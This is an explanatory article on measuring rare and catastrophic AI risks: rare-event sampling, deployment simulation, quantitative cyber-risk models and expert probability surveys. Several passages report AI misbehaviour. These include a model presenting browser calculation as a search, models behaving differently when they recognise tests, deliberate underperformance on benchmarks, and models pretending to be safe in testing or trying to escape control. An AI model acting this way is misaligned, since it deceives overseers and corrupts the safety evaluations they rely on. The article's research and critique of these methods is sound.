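*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used splitting on 10 open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its tool, RareTrap, requires only the prompts and the answers. RareTrap uses a small "surrogate" language model to turn a list of random numbers into a 40-token string, so that a small change in the numbers gives a slightly different prompt.

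The behaviours they measured were extremely long answers and endless repetition. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its high-effort setting, the stages were:

| Stage | Length threshold (tokens) | Share of the stage's answers that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 | 10% |
| 3 | 8,118 | 10% |
| 4 | 20,000 | 33.5% |

Multiplying the shares gives a probability of about 3.4 in 10,000, using 3,700 evaluations. The same number of plain samples would have produced about one such answer. The estimate for GPT-5.4 on its highest setting was 1.3%.

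Eshra and colleagues found that RareTrap agreed well with plain sampling in four cases, but they did not check the rarest events this way. RareTrap's estimates also depend heavily on the surrogate. For one Nvidia model, replacing the surrogate cut the estimated chance of an overlong answer from 54.5% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under identical conditions, not as rates users would experience.

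Length is an unusually convenient score because an answer has to pass 8,000 tokens on its way to 20,000. Dangerous help may have no similar measure of progress. An answer that gets half of a procedure right could be close to a harmful one or completely useless, and if the score doesn't track real progress, splitting will favor the wrong outputs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for a related method, the average estimate ranged from 5 to 12 in 100,000 depending on which internal signal was used to measure progress.

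Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) also practised on a harmless event. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, they estimated how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Their program cuts a story at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects it in a way that favours difficult text. They ran it with several strengths of this bias, then reweighted the results to correct for the bias. The technique comes from physics, where researchers use it to study rare changes in molecules, and it should work for other traits that a computer can score.

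### Replaying real conversations

None of these experiments compared a forecast with what an AI model did after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) did so for more common kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers, from OpenAI, took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI judge counted the misbehaviour in these replies. After release, the same judge counted it in real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations in total.

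In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 before looking at the actual rates. Across this release and earlier ones, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts.

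For GPT-5.4, the forecasts by Williams and colleagues were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Many rates did stay about the same, and the simulation was more useful for those that changed. Its largest error was for a behaviour in which the AI model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real software around the model, which engineers may be able to fix.

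Deployment simulation still relies on plain sampling, and OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times a day. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling riskier conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, much as importance sampling does.

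Researchers have checked estimates down to 1 in a billion for single tokens from tiny models, but only to around 1 in 10,000 for harmful answers from realistic ones. Forecasts of real use go down only to 1 in 200,000. Lower estimates may be right, but so far they rest on the method's assumptions.

### The wrong prompts

The rate of harmful outputs depends on the distribution of prompts used to measure it, and people who want to cause harm don't choose prompts at random. If an attacker finds a prompt that works every time and posts it online, a rate of 1 in a billion across ordinary prompts offers no protection. Even a prompt that works an average of once in 10,000 attempts gives an attacker who tries it 10,000 times a 63% chance of at least one success. Testers could instead measure the rate over prompts that attackers are likely to try, but attackers change their methods when old ones fail.

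Ordinary use changes as well. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next, although changes to the models' instructions during that time may explain part of this. When they replayed public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. That is still accurate enough to help outside auditors who can't see a company's records. But old conversations don't show how people use tools that didn't exist yet, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what AI models can do.

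### The judge's mistakes

A tester also needs a judge, usually another AI model, to identify harmful answers. As with warnings of tipping points, false alarms matter more when real cases are rare. If 1 answer in a million is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, the measured rate will be about 100 times too high. People can review the flagged answers and remove most false alarms, but they won't see the harmful answers that the judge missed. More efficient sampling doesn't fix either error, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how often the judge flags an answer.

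Catastrophic outputs may be especially hard to recognise. A judge can spot an insult from the text alone, but to tell whether an engineering plan would cause mass death, the judge must predict what would happen if someone carried it out. The Alignment Research Center says it doesn't know how to build a detector that catches most catastrophic actions but that an AI model can avoid triggering while still being useful. Judges that look for deception often rely on the AI model's written reasoning, which Williams and colleagues warn may be incomplete or misleading in future models.

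### AI models that behave differently in tests

All these methods assume that an AI model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to classify each one as a test or a real conversation. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from standard tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

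A model may be able to identify tests when asked without behaving differently because of them. In tests of whether GPT-5.2 would deceive or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. These mentions also appeared to affect its decisions more often than mentions in replayed conversations did.

If an AI model can recognise tests, the measured rate of harmful outputs could be far too low. For example, a model might recognise 999 tests in 1,000, always behave well in those, and act harmfully 1% of the time when it detects no test. A tester would measure a rate of 1 in 100,000, while the rate in real use would be close to 1 in 100. Taking more samples would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

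Replaying real conversations makes tests harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 labelled only 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests. But few past conversations gave a model the opportunity to do something catastrophic, so testers usually have to invent one, and the invented situation may look like a test.

Low-probability estimation might help detect AI models that only pretend to be safe during testing. The Alignment Research Center argues that such a model will occasionally mistake a test for real use and attempt a catastrophic action. Catastrophic actions are complicated, so a safe model would almost never perform one by accident, and even a tiny estimated rate would be a sign of deception. The argument is plausible, but it requires estimates of probabilities too small to sample and a judge with almost no false alarms, and testers have neither for large AI models.

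Even an accurate rate of harmful outputs isn't enough to estimate the rate of catastrophes. If 1 answer in a million gives dangerous help, a service that gives a billion answers a day gives such help 1,000 times a day. How many people die as a result depends on the steps between the answer and the damage, and testing an AI model's outputs doesn't measure those steps.

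## Can the path from AI capability to harm be given numbers?

To estimate the damage an AI model's abilities could cause, an analyst has to estimate who would use them, how often and how successfully, and how much harm the victims would suffer. SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how to manage AI risks, published a detailed attempt at this in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

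They treat the yearly harm from one kind of attack as a product of four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In an invented example, 10 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million:

10 × 20 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million a year

AI could change all four factors. It might attract new criminals, let each one work faster, make attacks more likely to succeed and help thieves find more valuable data. If it raises each factor by 50%, the expected harm is multiplied by 1.5⁴, or about five, and reaches $51 million. Someone who studied only one factor would find an increase of 50%. Researchers call the increase over a world without AI the uplift.

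### Choosing scenarios and breaking them down

SaferAI begins by choosing scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack, and Murray and colleagues' example categories allow 560 combinations. The team dropped unrealistic combinations (such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded military systems), near-duplicates and those in which they expected AI to give attackers little help. They favoured attacks that were already common. Nine scenarios remained, ranging from phishing (fraudulent messages) by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

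The second step breaks each scenario into parts that experts can estimate. An attack succeeds only if every stage succeeds, so its chance of success is the product of the stages' probabilities, each conditional on the earlier stages having succeeded. The 5% in the example could come from three stages with chances of 50%, 40% and 25%. If AI raised each of these by a seventh, the attack's chance of success would rise by about half, to 7.5%.

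Some stages offer an attacker more than one route. One route might work 30% of the time and another 20%. If the attacker can try both and their outcomes are independent, the chance of getting through is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8, or 44%. If trying one route rules out the other, the chance is at most 30%.

Dividing an attack more finely makes each part easier to estimate and to match with a test of AI. But Murray and colleagues warn that a detailed list of routes leaves some out, whereas an expert who estimates a whole stage can allow for unlisted routes without naming them. Experts who picture different routes may also give inconsistent estimates. The cyber models therefore stay fairly coarse, with at most 14 stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' objectives. The models treat each stage as either a success or a failure, so they leave out partial successes.

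In the third step, the team estimates every factor for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They use crime statistics, incident reports and case studies, mostly from before attackers widely adopted AI. These records have the same gaps that cyber insurers face, and criminals don't publish their failed attempts.

A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test whether reviewers were checking the numbers carefully, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities given to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and planted errors. A plausible estimate that nobody can check against data could still be wrong.

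### Estimating what AI adds

The fourth step is to choose indicators of what an AI model can do. SaferAI uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, because they are cheap and anyone can run them on a new model. After examining about two dozen, it selected Cybench, which contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them.

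| Benchmark | Earlier score | Score that SaferAI treated as current in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 12.5% (GPT-4o, May 2024) | 55% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| BountyBench | 5% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025) | 12.5% (OpenAI's Codex with o3) |

The study's results for "current" AI describe the models of late 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. Its results for a hypothetical model that can solve every task on both benchmarks may now be the better guide. Once real models reach that level, analysts can't use the benchmarks to tell a dangerous model from a more dangerous one, and they will need harder tests and new estimates.

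Next, experts estimate the uplift. The team arranges a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and picks about five. For each task, experts assume that it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve and that attackers have full access to the model. They then estimate a factor, such as the number of attackers or the chance of getting through a given stage. Repeating this for every factor produces a table that converts a benchmark score into a level of risk.

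This takes a lot of work, because one scenario with ten factors and five levels of difficulty requires 50 estimates from each expert, and every estimate includes a best guess, a range and a level of confidence. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one scenario, in which criminals lock a small company's files and demand a ransom. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model to simulate five experts, which a later section examines.

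In an earlier study, Rodriguez and colleagues measured resources instead of probability. They looked for steps that use at least 10% of an attack's resources and estimated how much AI reduces the resources those steps need. This reduction may be easier to measure than a probability, but an analyst still has to work out how many more attacks would result from it. Murray and colleagues chose probability because it suits more kinds of risk and is easier to combine across steps.

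The sixth step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. The team fits a curve to each expert's best guess and range. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values together. After many runs, the results form a distribution of expected yearly losses.

Taking all the values in a run from the same expert can make a large difference to the average. Suppose one expert thinks AI changes nothing, and another thinks it doubles all four factors. In the example above, the first expects $10 million a year and the second $160 million, so the average is $85 million. If the computer chose an expert separately for each factor, the average would be only $51 million, because most runs would mix the two views. An expert who thinks AI helps with one part of an attack will often think it helps with the others,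 and mixing the answers would hide this pattern.

### What the nine cyber models found

Murray and colleagues found that the AI of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase for phishing by amateurs. An AI model that could solve every benchmark task generally increased losses further. AI did not consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones.

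To see which factors caused the uplift, the team compared their logarithms, which add up when the factors themselves multiply. For example, if AI tripled the number of attackers, raised the damage by half and changed nothing else, the attackers' share of the uplift would be:

ln 3 / (ln 3 + ln 1.5) = 73%

No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. A company or regulator that tracked only the success rate of attacks would therefore miss much of the estimated change.

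In two scenarios, state espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected losses. Murray and colleagues offer two explanations. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline ranges, which can lower an average even when the best guess goes up.

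An invented case shows how. For quantities such as damage, the team uses a curve whose average is:

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

| | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | $1 million | $2 million | $20 million | $4.8 million |
| With AI | $1 million | $2.2 million | $4 million | $2.3 million |

The best guess rises by 10% but the average falls by half, so the apparent decreases are poor evidence that AI makes anyone safer. The same problem could also have lowered the estimated uplift in the other seven scenarios.

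Both human and simulated experts estimated the ransom scenario for small companies, so their answers can be compared. The humans expected a much larger increase in losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. They also disagreed widely with one another about quantities such as the number of attackers, especially for the most capable AI. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

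Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers in decisions. They published the numbers so that critics could say which one they disagree with and why. This is an advantage over a one-word rating such as "high", which two people can agree on while disagreeing about every step behind it.

### Thresholds from Bayesian networks

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the decision that the numbers should inform. Many AI companies have published thresholds at which they promise extra safeguards. Most depend on what an AI model can do and use undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant". A few contain numbers. The start-up Magic set its limit at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. OpenAI proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity in an early framework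 but dropped that threshold from later versions. The thresholds generally don't include probabilities.

Jackson and her co-authors propose calculating the probability with a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and their dependencies with a conditional probability at each node. Suppose an attack has two stages that both depend on whether an AI model's hidden skill level is high or low, and a test gives some evidence about that level. The numbers in this example are invented.

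| | High skill | Low skill |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that each stage succeeds | 60% | 10% |
| Chance of passing the test | 90% | 20% |

Before the test, the chance that both stages succeed is:

0.2 × 0.6² + 0.8 × 0.1² = 8%

Each stage taken alone has a 20% chance, so an analyst who treated the stages as independent would get 4%, half the right answer. If the AI model passes the test, the probability that its skill is high becomes:

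(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 53%

The chance of a successful attack then rises from 8% to about 20%. If a regulator had set the threshold at 10%, passing the test would put the AI model over it. The network can also be used to infer causes from outcomes. If the test result were unknown and an attack had succeeded at both stages, the probability of high skill would be 90%.

SaferAI draws its models as Bayesian networks too, but each follows one attack from its start to the resulting loss. Jackson and colleagues want a network of the wider situation, with nodes for defences as well as attacks, that analysts can keep updating. So far they have published a diagram for phishing, which ends with the chance that an employee opens a malicious email. The diagram is an illustration and doesn't establish a threshold. They found plenty of information about phishing but no standard way to convert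 test results into probabilities. In the invented example, nobody would therefore know how to obtain the 90% and 20% in the last row of the table.

Larger networks also need many more probabilities. A full table for a node with ten causes, each present or absent, contains 2¹⁰, or 1,024, probabilities. Ordinary Bayesian networks also can't contain loops, as Jackson and colleagues note in their later report on the expert workshop. In a crime wave, success attracts more attackers, who learn from one another and succeed more often. To model this loop, an analyst would have to add time steps to the network or use one of the feedback simulations described earlier.

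Even an accurate network wouldn't determine where to put the threshold. Jackson and colleagues regard that as a choice for society and point out that the people exposed to the risk usually have little control over it.

### Covering more risks with rougher numbers

Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI, the framework of Wisakanto and colleagues, covers a wider range of risks in less detail. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. Assessors work through a list under four main headings: the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect.

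For each feature on the list, assessors imagine that it alone rises to its highest plausible level and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from an AI system doing something badly, such as giving wrong medical advice, and harm from it doing well something that nobody should want done. They also look for harmful combinations, such as a system that plans well but is poor at foreseeing side effects. This can uncover risks that a selection based on past attacks would miss.

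Assessors then trace how each harm could spread through society and place its likelihood and severity in the broad bands described earlier. A spreadsheet tool combines the results into a report card. According to Murray and colleagues, the framework estimates likelihood with three factors:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying uncertain estimates widens the range of the result. Suppose an assessor puts the first factor between 0.1 and 1, the second between 0.001 and 0.01, and the third between 0.01 and 0.1. Each range spans a factor of ten, but their product spans a factor of 1,000, from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. The assessor could still use such a range to tell that one risk is far greater than another, but rarely to tell whether a safeguard that halves the risk is worth its cost.

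The two approaches could be combined. A broad survey with rough bands could identify the scenarios that matter most, and a team could then model those in detail. This would reduce SaferAI's dependence on familiar attacks, although assessors would still have to judge which unfamiliar scenarios are plausible.

### Errors in both directions

Nine scenarios can't add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up breadth to make each scenario detailed enough to estimate. They expect entirely new kinds of attack to be a small part of the risk over the following twelve months. That assumption is reasonable for ordinary crime over a single year but weaker for catastrophes, which may well come from something new.

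The total is a lower bound because some scenarios are missing, so it can show that a risk is too high but not that it is low enough. If a regulator would tolerate $1 billion of expected harm a year, a modelled total of $3 billion is too high whatever the missing scenarios would add, but a total of $100 million is inconclusive because they could push it over the limit.

Even this use works only if the included estimates aren't too high, and some of SaferAI's assumptions raise them. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers get past an AI company's safeguards and have full use of its model, because determined attackers could still do so in 2025. They also leave out improvements in defence, arguing that attackers tend to adopt new tools faster than defenders. If defenders in the first example used AI to halve the success rate, the expected harm would be about $25 million a year instead of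 $51 million.

Defence can improve quickly. Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which AI models wrote personalised phishing emails as effective as those of human experts. In the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected about 97% of phishing emails with no false alarms. Attackers would then look for messages that the detector misses. A fixed chain of probabilities can't represent how each side adapts to the other, so analysts would have to revise their models often or simulate both sides. Missing scenarios make the total risk estimate too low and unmodelled defences make it too high, so the direction of the overall error is unknown.

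Dependence between the factors is another source of error. Five factors form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten form 45. SaferAI accounts for some of this dependence by making each stage depend on the one before and on the AI model's benchmark score, and by sampling one expert at a time. But it doesn't model the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, though easier attacks would probably attract more people.

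An error in the benchmark scores would affect every scenario at once. An AI model might score too low because testers didn't get the best out of it, or because it underperformed on purpose. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other factor in a network that included it. Such an error resembles the shared fault that disables all of a reactor's pumps, and adding more scenarios based on the same scores wouldn't reduce it.

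The step from a benchmark score to a real attack is the hardest to defend. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests the ability to deceive people, yet the largest estimated uplift for the AI of late 2025 was in phishing. The simulated experts had to infer skill at deception in that scenario from skill at technical puzzles. Their conclusion may well be right, since language models can clearly write persuasive messages, but the benchmark scores provide little evidence for it.

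Direct experiments would be better evidence. In an uplift study, researchers give the same task to people with and without an AI model and compare the results. Murray and colleagues agree that such studies measure the right thing, but say that they are expensive, that nobody could run a realistic one on state espionage, and that an experiment can't measure the effect of AI models that don't exist yet. They hope to publish predictions before future uplift studies begin, which would allow a partial test of their method.

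### From cybercrime to catastrophe

SaferAI reported harm as the expected dollar loss per year, which can hide a small chance of catastrophe. In the first example, the criminals succeed ten times a year and cause an average of $1 million in damage each time. Suppose that 1 success in 10,000 costs $5 billion and the others cost $500,000. The average is still $1 million, so the expected harm is still $10 million a year, but there is now a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $5 billion loss. If AI raises the number of attackers, their attempts and their success rate each by half, that chance becomes about 1 in 300.

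The experts' ranges don't reveal this possibility, because they describe uncertainty about the average damage, not how much damage varies between attacks. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates the risk when the damage has a heavy tail, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. An analyst could replace the average with a generalised Pareto distribution, but would then have to estimate the tail index, which raises the difficulties described earlier.

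Multiplying a baseline by an uplift also fails when the baseline is zero, as it is for many proposed AI catastrophes. If amateurs have never attacked a certain kind of industrial plant, multiplying their current number of attacks by ten still gives zero. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to estimate the number of such attacks directly, which they consider a different and harder problem.

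The historical record can at least put an upper limit on the rate of biological attacks. If a certain type of attack had not occurred in thirty years, the rule of three would put its rate at no more than 0.1 a year, with 95% confidence. If AI made such attacks five times as frequent, the limit would rise to 0.5 a year. But the true baseline rate could be a thousand times lower than its limit, and then the rate with AI would be 0.0005 a year. A reliable estimate of uplift is therefore not enough to determine the absolute risk.

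Murray and colleagues describe work by Luca Righetti, who in 2025 converted possible results of AI tests into estimates of bioterrorism risk. In one example, an analyst supposes tests show that AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science undergraduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza, then estimates how much more likely an epidemic started by a lone attacker would become. This approach separates a quantity that researchers could try to measure from quantities they must judge, such as how many capable people would want to cause an epidemic.

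Loss of control fits the method less well. Murray and colleagues think it can be modelled the same way, because it too involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But a world without AI can't serve as a baseline here, and Jackson and colleagues point out that researchers have no equivalent of MITRE ATT&CK for the steps involved. The four factors also change meaning. The attackers would be copies of an AI model, which might all share one flaw, and the number of attempts would depend on how often the model tries to escape control. Benchmarks of skill don't measure that tendency, so analysts would need other tests or expert judgement.

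## What are experts' probabilities worth, and what could replace them?

SaferAI asked its experts about one step of one attack at a time. Most published probabilities of an AI catastrophe come instead from asking an expert for the chance of the whole event, which people in the field call p(doom). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Harford (2026) quotes him in *The problem with P(doom)* and jokes that people make up such numbers because there are too many considerations to keep in one head.

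### Tournaments and surveys

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was a more careful attempt. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the organisers expected discussion, teamwork and cash prizes to bring the two groups' forecasts together, but in most risk categories the forecasts stayed apart.

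| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

One way to choose between the groups is to see who has been right so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the groups were about equally accurate overall. That gives no reason to prefer either group's figure for 2100. It also says little about whether either group can judge extinction, because skill at predicting the next three years may not carry over to an unprecedented event decades away. (A later section works out how many outcomes it takes to test a small probability.)

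The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a follow-up in April and May 2023 that paired 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.1% and the concerned group put it at 25%, a 250-fold difference. The institute picked people who disagreed strongly, so this difference doesn't show how far experts in general disagree. Part of it also came from the definition of existential catastrophe, which covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the institute asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 1% and 32%, a 32-fold difference.

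The rest of the disagreement seems to concern what counts as evidence. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) recounts that the concerned group gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The concerned group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. People who disagree about how far to trust such arguments can read the same papers and still reach different conclusions.

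The institute's newest figures come from a panel that it surveys repeatedly. In May and June 2026 it asked AI experts for the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. Slow progress means that AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and rapid progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The middle row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

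| Experts' median | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Moving from slow to rapid progress multiplies the risk by five for the later dates and by about twelve for 2030. These increases are far smaller than the 250-fold gap of 2023, so different expectations about the speed of AI probably explain only part of that gap. Superforecasters have been moving towards the experts on the importance of AI. Both groups rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

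A second large panel sounds much more alarmed, but it used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports on an MIT study in which 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three anonymous rounds, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A $100 billion loss is far less severe than the death of 10% of humanity, which is more than 800 million people.

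The institute's panel also answered a question closer to MIT's, about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031. These imply a chance of roughly 16% by 2031. If the MIT study's 18 risks are independent and each has a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If either all 18 happen or none do, it is 10%. The two panels roughly agree only if the MIT catastrophes nearly always coincide, or if the MIT experts were mostly thinking of harms that the other question left out, and nobody asked either panel which was the case.

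### One in twenty or one in 15 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute gave people from the same sample examples of low probabilities and had them answer as odds, in the form "1 in so many". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower.

The follow-up introduced the examples and the odds format together, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show that the lower figure is right. Someone who thinks "very unlikely" may type 1% when asked for a percentage because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. The same person may copy the scale of the examples when given some, so neither answer need reflect a considered belief.

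An institute staff member, replying to a reader of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, said that the size of the format's effect had surprised the team, which had spent little time on this problem when designing the tournament. The staff member expected it to matter less for participants, since the specialists mostly had settled views and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect would matter. If the format shifted superforecasters' answers by a factor of ten instead of 750,000, their 0.38% could as easily have been 0.04%.

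### Multiplying guesses

Experts might do better if they broke the question into parts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which lists six steps that would all have to happen by 2070. Carlsmith estimated the chance of each step, given the ones before, and multiplied the six estimates. The product was about 5%, and he later raised his overall estimate to about 10%.

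In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates adapted the steps and asked 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk about them. The questions assumed that someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI with broadly human-level abilities. "Aligned" AI pursues the goals its makers intend.

| Step, given the ones before | Average answer |
|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
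| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that still looks useful | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 57.0% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| All six (product) | 18.7% |

Bates, a health economist, argued that multiplying averages is misleading when people disagree this much. He ran a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%. Their geometric mean, an average found by multiplying the values and taking a root, was 1.6%. One very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers can't make up for it because a probability can't exceed 100%.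 Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

The arithmetic is correct, but 1.6% is the wrong number for most decisions. Suppose that half of 1,000 planets like ours face a 20% risk of catastrophe and half face a 0.1% risk, and nobody knows which kind they live on. About 100 planets in the first group will suffer a catastrophe, and perhaps one in the second, so the risk to a planet picked at random is 10%. The geometric mean of the two risks is only 1.4%, and an insurer who based premiums on it would collect too little to cover claims.

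*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* tested Bates's argument on Carlsmith's own figures by widening the uncertainty around each one. The median result fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. For any two uncertain quantities *x* and *y*, the average of the product is:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

The last term, the covariance, measures whether *x* and *y* tend to be high together. If *x* and *y* are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the average of their product equals the product of their averages, however uncertain each quantity is.

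The test also reversed the question, to ask about survival instead of catastrophe. Some researchers think catastrophe is the default unless people solve a series of problems, so survival requires every step to succeed. Widening the uncertainty then lowers the typical chance of survival, and the same method that made the world look safer makes it look more dangerous. Because the direction of the result depends on how the question is worded, the result isn't evidence about AI.

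Correlation between the steps matters much more than the choice of average. Suppose each of six steps has a probability of either 90% or 30%, and both values are equally likely.

| | Typical (median) risk | Mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| Steps vary independently | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| All six are high or low together | anywhere from 0.07% to 53% | 27% |

Bates acknowledged that his method is "incredibly brittle" to correlation. The reviews of Carlsmith's report provide some evidence of such correlation. *A Model-based Approach* gives the reviewers' median risk as 9.15%, but the curve it fitted to their answers, treating the steps as unrelated, implies that half of experts would put the risk below 1%. Reviewers who were pessimistic about one step were probably pessimistic about others. Mixing their answers creates imaginary experts who are more optimistic than the real ones, which is why SaferAI took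 all the values in a run from the same expert.

Part of Bates's argument still holds. An average can conceal a few terrible possibilities among many safe ones, as with the hidden flaw in the first section, and finding out which possibility is real is then very valuable. In Bates's simulations, the most useful difference between the low and high results was on the fifth step, whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI, so he recommended more research there.

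### Should governments use these numbers?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) repeat an argument they first published in 2024, that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic.

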